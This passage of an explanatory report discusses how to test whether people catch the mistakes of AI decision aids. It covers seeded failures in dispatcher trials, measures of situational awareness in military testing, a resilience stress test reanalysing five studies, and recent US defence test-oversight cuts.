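| 1 in 10 | 960 | 16 |
| 1 in 50 | 4,800 | 80 |
| 1 in 500 | 48,000 | 800 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because the calculation is based on independent failures. Few services could afford 800 simulated shifts, so almost any affordable trial will make failures more common than they are in operations and will probably overstate how often people catch them.

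The organisers can measure some of this distortion by making the AI fail on 1 call in 10 for one group and 1 in 50 for another. If people catch 70% of failures at the higher rate and 50% at the lower one, the service should expect them to catch less than 50% in daily work. If the two groups catch about the same share, the artificial rate may matter less. The organisers can also separately analyse whether each dispatcher catches the first failure she meets, when she doesn't yet know that the trial contains any. But with 40 dispatchers, that would measure the catch rate only to within about 15 percentage points.

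The seeded failures should also look like real ones. The easiest way to ensure this is to reuse mistakes the software made while running silently on live calls. Invented mistakes may be too obvious, and a tester thinking only of false alerts may forget to include cardiac arrests that produce no alert.

### Difficult cases

If difficult cases are rare, the organisers have to include more of them than a dispatcher would normally get. They should then report the results for these cases separately, because an overall average could reverse the conclusion. Suppose dispatchers get 10% of ordinary calls and 20% of calls on bad lines wrong without the tool, and 6% and 30% wrong with it. If 40% of the trial calls are on bad lines, the tool raises the overall error rate in the trial from 14% to 15.6%. If only 5% of real calls are on bad lines, the tool would lower the error rate in use from 10.5% to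 7.2%. The service should probably adopt the tool and switch it off when the line is bad.

### After the rollout

If the service introduces the tool in one control room at a time, the rooms still waiting for it serve as a comparison group. If dispatchers who have had the tool for six months do worse in the simulator without it than colleagues who have never had it, they have probably lost some skill or changed how they listen. The Polish colonoscopy study had no such comparison group.

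To find errors of omission, the service has to check calls in which neither the software nor the dispatcher suspected anything. If one in 1,000 of these calls involves a missed cardiac arrest, auditors would have to review about 3,000 calls for a 95% chance of finding one. Matching calls to ambulance and hospital records would take much less work. Command posts rarely have equivalent records, so it is more important to get their simulated trials right.

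Trial results also go out of date as the software changes. The National Academies committee wanted developers to test updates with users before releasing them, particularly updates that change what people see or how the system behaves. It also proposed a repository where users could report odd or mistaken behaviour. These reports can't be used to calculate the share of errors people catch, since people don't report errors they haven't noticed, but they can show which failures to seed in the next trial.

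All this would be excessive for a tool whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. If an organisation can do only part of it, the unaided comparison and the seeded failures seem the most valuable, because without them the organisation can't tell whether the tool helps or what happens when the tool is wrong.

### Measuring awareness in military tests

Most military systems go through a final operational test before the forces receive them. Many systems must "maintain or improve situational awareness", but testers have no standard way to measure it. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, by three researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, argues that testers measured awareness inconsistently and rarely objectively. Testers relied mostly on surveys, which do not correlate strongly with how well a mission goes. The paper does not count how many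 tests had these faults, so this is expert judgement. However, the institute provides analytical support to the Pentagon's test office, so its researchers should know the office's practices well.

The researchers blamed the problem partly on disagreement about what situational awareness is, and partly on the difficulty of measuring it under realistic combat conditions. SAGAT requires pausing the task to question participants, which is impossible with a helicopter in flight. Testers could halt a ground exercise to question a platoon, but this would interrupt the realistic fight that the test is supposed to provide. They also need to know the right answers, and when two forces manoeuvre freely against each other, even the organisers may not know who could have seen what at a given moment.

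One solution is to question the same operators in a simulator. Another is what the paper terms an excursion, a separate event of less than a day in which some of the participants carry out a more limited mission with planned pauses. Both give up some realism to get objective scores. For a system meant to improve awareness, the paper also calls for a requirement that specifies which level of awareness it should improve, and a comparison with operators using the older system.

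Testers can ask some questions without stopping the task. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the operator gets a signal that a question is waiting, accepts it when she has a moment, and answers as she works. How quickly she answers correctly indicates her awareness, and how long she takes to accept the question indicates her workload. Roth and colleagues describe a less artificial version, in which somebody playing the commander asks a pilot for her assessment and what she plans to do next, as a real commander might well do.

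Expert observers can catch lapses that other measures miss. In an Army programme called SUMIT, observers saw participants miss threats that passed through a sensor's view while they were looking elsewhere, and overlook a message that one of their aircraft was under fire. According to Roth and colleagues, neither SPAM nor self-ratings picked up these lapses. But observers can't see what someone is thinking, so they will do better at spotting missed events than at judging whether a pilot understood what she saw.

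The Institute for Defense Analyses researchers also proposed using the reports that units already send. Commanders list the facts they most need, known as essential elements of information, and testers could compare the reports with what was really there. In an invented example, a crew asked to find 50 items reports 40 of them (80%) and describes 36 correctly (72%). This measure does not interrupt anyone, but the researchers stressed that it had not been validated. With AI teammates, a crew could also score well without reading the reports if the software drafts them.

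### The Resilience Stress Test

A low catch rate can mean that people abandoned correct answers because of the AI, or that they never knew the answers. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes a Resilience Stress Test that can distinguish these two cases. The paper is a single-author preprint and applies the test only to data other researchers had already collected.

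The test has two forms, one of which is for AI that sometimes gives bad advice. People answer each question, see the advice and answer again. For the questions where the advice is wrong, the researcher subtracts the share of correct initial answers from the share of correct final answers. If 70% of a group's initial answers were right and 45% were right after the advice, the change would be −25 percentage points. Another group that started at 45% and stayed there would have the same final score, but the advice would have done it no harm on average. Teaching people to resist bad advice might help the first group, while the second needs to get better at the task.

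The other form is for an AI that gets worse and stays worse. The researcher measures performance before the change, *q*₀, and then in each of several later blocks, *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on. Dividing each later score by *q*₀ gives the share of the original performance that remains:

*pₖ* = *qₖ* / *q*₀

deepest loss = 1 − the lowest *pₖ*

preserved function = 1 − the average of (1 − *pₖ*)

A block in which people do better than at baseline counts as no loss. In an invented example, baseline accuracy is 0.8 and four later blocks score 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8. The remaining shares of baseline accuracy are 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1, so the deepest loss is 0.5, or 50%. The average loss is 0.1875, so the preserved function is 1 − 0.1875, or about 0.81.

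Someone who scored 0.65 in all four blocks would also have a preserved function of 0.81, but her deepest loss would be only 19% and she would never recover. A brief collapse might do more harm than a small permanent loss among users of a conflict detector, while the reverse might be true in a screening programme, so a trial should report both preserved function and deepest loss.

### What five older studies showed

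Liu reanalysed five studies with 1,074 participants. Three of them give these results for cases in which the AI was wrong:

| Task | People | Right before advice | Right after advice | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 | 51.2% | 34.0% | −17.2 |
| Dermatology | 223 | 51.0% | 43.9% | −7.1 |
| Planning trips | 258 | 47.3% | 45.7% | −1.6 |

The trip-planning study shows why the initial answer matters. Final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task, but people's initial answers varied in much the same way, so most of the difference was there before they saw any advice. Without the initial answers, bad advice could seem to have done much more damage in some versions than in others.

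In the art study, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. They may have been more stubborn rather than better at recognising bad advice. Liu therefore wants researchers to also report how people perform when the advice is good. The team-error formula counts correct advice that people overrule for the same reason.

In the fourth study, 100 people chose chess moves with an AI. For one group, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after 20 of the 30 trials. This group chose good moves 70% of the time in the ten trials before the change, 21% in the next five and 33% in the last five, giving a preserved function of 0.39. Their initial choices, made before they saw the advice, did not get noticeably worse, so the worse advice very probably caused the decline.

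In the last study, 249 people solved logic problems, and some had a tutorial to help them judge their own performance. Among those who had judged themselves inaccurately, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14. But the tutorial had no clear effect on how often people were right when the AI was wrong. The estimated effect was a drop of 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 8.9 points to a gain of 6.0. A tutorial can therefore help people judge their own performance without measurably improving how they handle bad advice, though this study can't rule out a modest benefit.

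The test has weaknesses that would matter in a trial. The chess baseline came from people who already had good advice, so losing that help counted as a failure to cope. Suppose someone gets 50% right alone and 80% with a good AI. If the AI deteriorates and she sensibly ignores it, she goes back to 50%, and the formula records a loss of 37.5%. Liu's recommended protocol allows unaided performance as a baseline instead, and a trial should measure both baselines.

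The test may also understate the harm from a tool that shows its advice immediately, because people in the test answer before they see the advice. In the art and dermatology studies, the AI was wrong on 5 of 24 cases, far more often than most organisations would accept. Liu had also inspected the datasets while developing the method, so they test it less rigorously than new experiments would. Subtracting the initial score is still an easy improvement for any trial that records answers before and after the advice.

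### Medicine and aviation

Medical researchers often test AI in stages. An early stage is silent running, in which the AI assesses patients but staff don't see its output. Researchers used it for Google's breast-screening AI. Silent running can measure the AI's errors and the staff's unaided errors on the same patients, but it can't measure how often staff would catch the AI's errors, because they don't see what it produces.

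A small clinical study can follow, in which staff see the output under close supervision. Under DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline for this stage, researchers should report when users disagreed with the AI and why, what errors and safety problems occurred, and how they changed the system during the study. These details would have helped to explain the Copenhagen result. But the guideline doesn't oblige a hospital to run such a study. The National Academies committee repeated an observation by Beede and colleagues that there was no requirement to evaluate AI systems in real-world settings, and that developers did not usually do so.

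The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning separates AI that assists a person from AI that works in a team with one. It divides teaming into cooperation, in which the AI does tasks allocated in advance, and collaboration, in which the person and the AI work on a shared goal and adjust to each other. Only collaboration requires shared situational awareness, so the type of teaming determines what a trial should measure. If a planning aid and a controller are supposed to revise a plan together, a trial has to check whether each has the information the other is relying on. The agency began consulting on more formal guidance in November 2025.

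### American defence testing in 2026

The most detailed American requirements are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must evaluate whether users can predict what a system will do, including when it goes beyond its expected limits, and can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers must also use data that the developer has never seen. Each programme needs a plan for monitoring the system in service and criteria for retesting it.

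These rules address several weaknesses of the Air Force's DASH events, which were not formal operational tests. However, the manual does not set a minimum catch rate or specify how many failures testers should seed. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until procedures for testing them mature, so as issued it does not cover language models, which American forces now use with Maven. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice on testing systems that are still in development.

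In December 2025, Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, recommended that the U.S. Defense Department's weapon-testing policies require repeated testing and continuing input from users. The department agreed with seven of the agency's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

By then, the office that oversees operational testing had far fewer people. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), argued that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. The main changes appear in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026):

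| | Before | After the order | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 (fiscal year 2024) | n/a | 173 (fiscal year 2025) |

Other counts of the original civilian staff range from 82 to 126. By the table's figures, the office went from about three programmes per civilian post to nearly four, even after removing a third of the programmes from its list. Staff told GAO they had been given more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well, and warned that weapons with undocumented shortcomings were more likely to reach the forces. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

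The armed services' own test agencies still run operational tests, but the cuts have left fewer independent experts to question a weak test plan. Under the manual, the office approves exceptions to the AI testing rules only for programmes on its oversight list. Oversight is also less certain for programmes on the middle tier, a faster route to service that is outside the office's formal mandate, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some of the office's staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests.

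On 30 July 2026, the office also restricted public access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports and identify weaknesses in American defences. That is a real risk, but the restriction also prevents outside researchers from comparing a system's test results with its later performance in service. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to publish the reports online. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth to demand an explanation.
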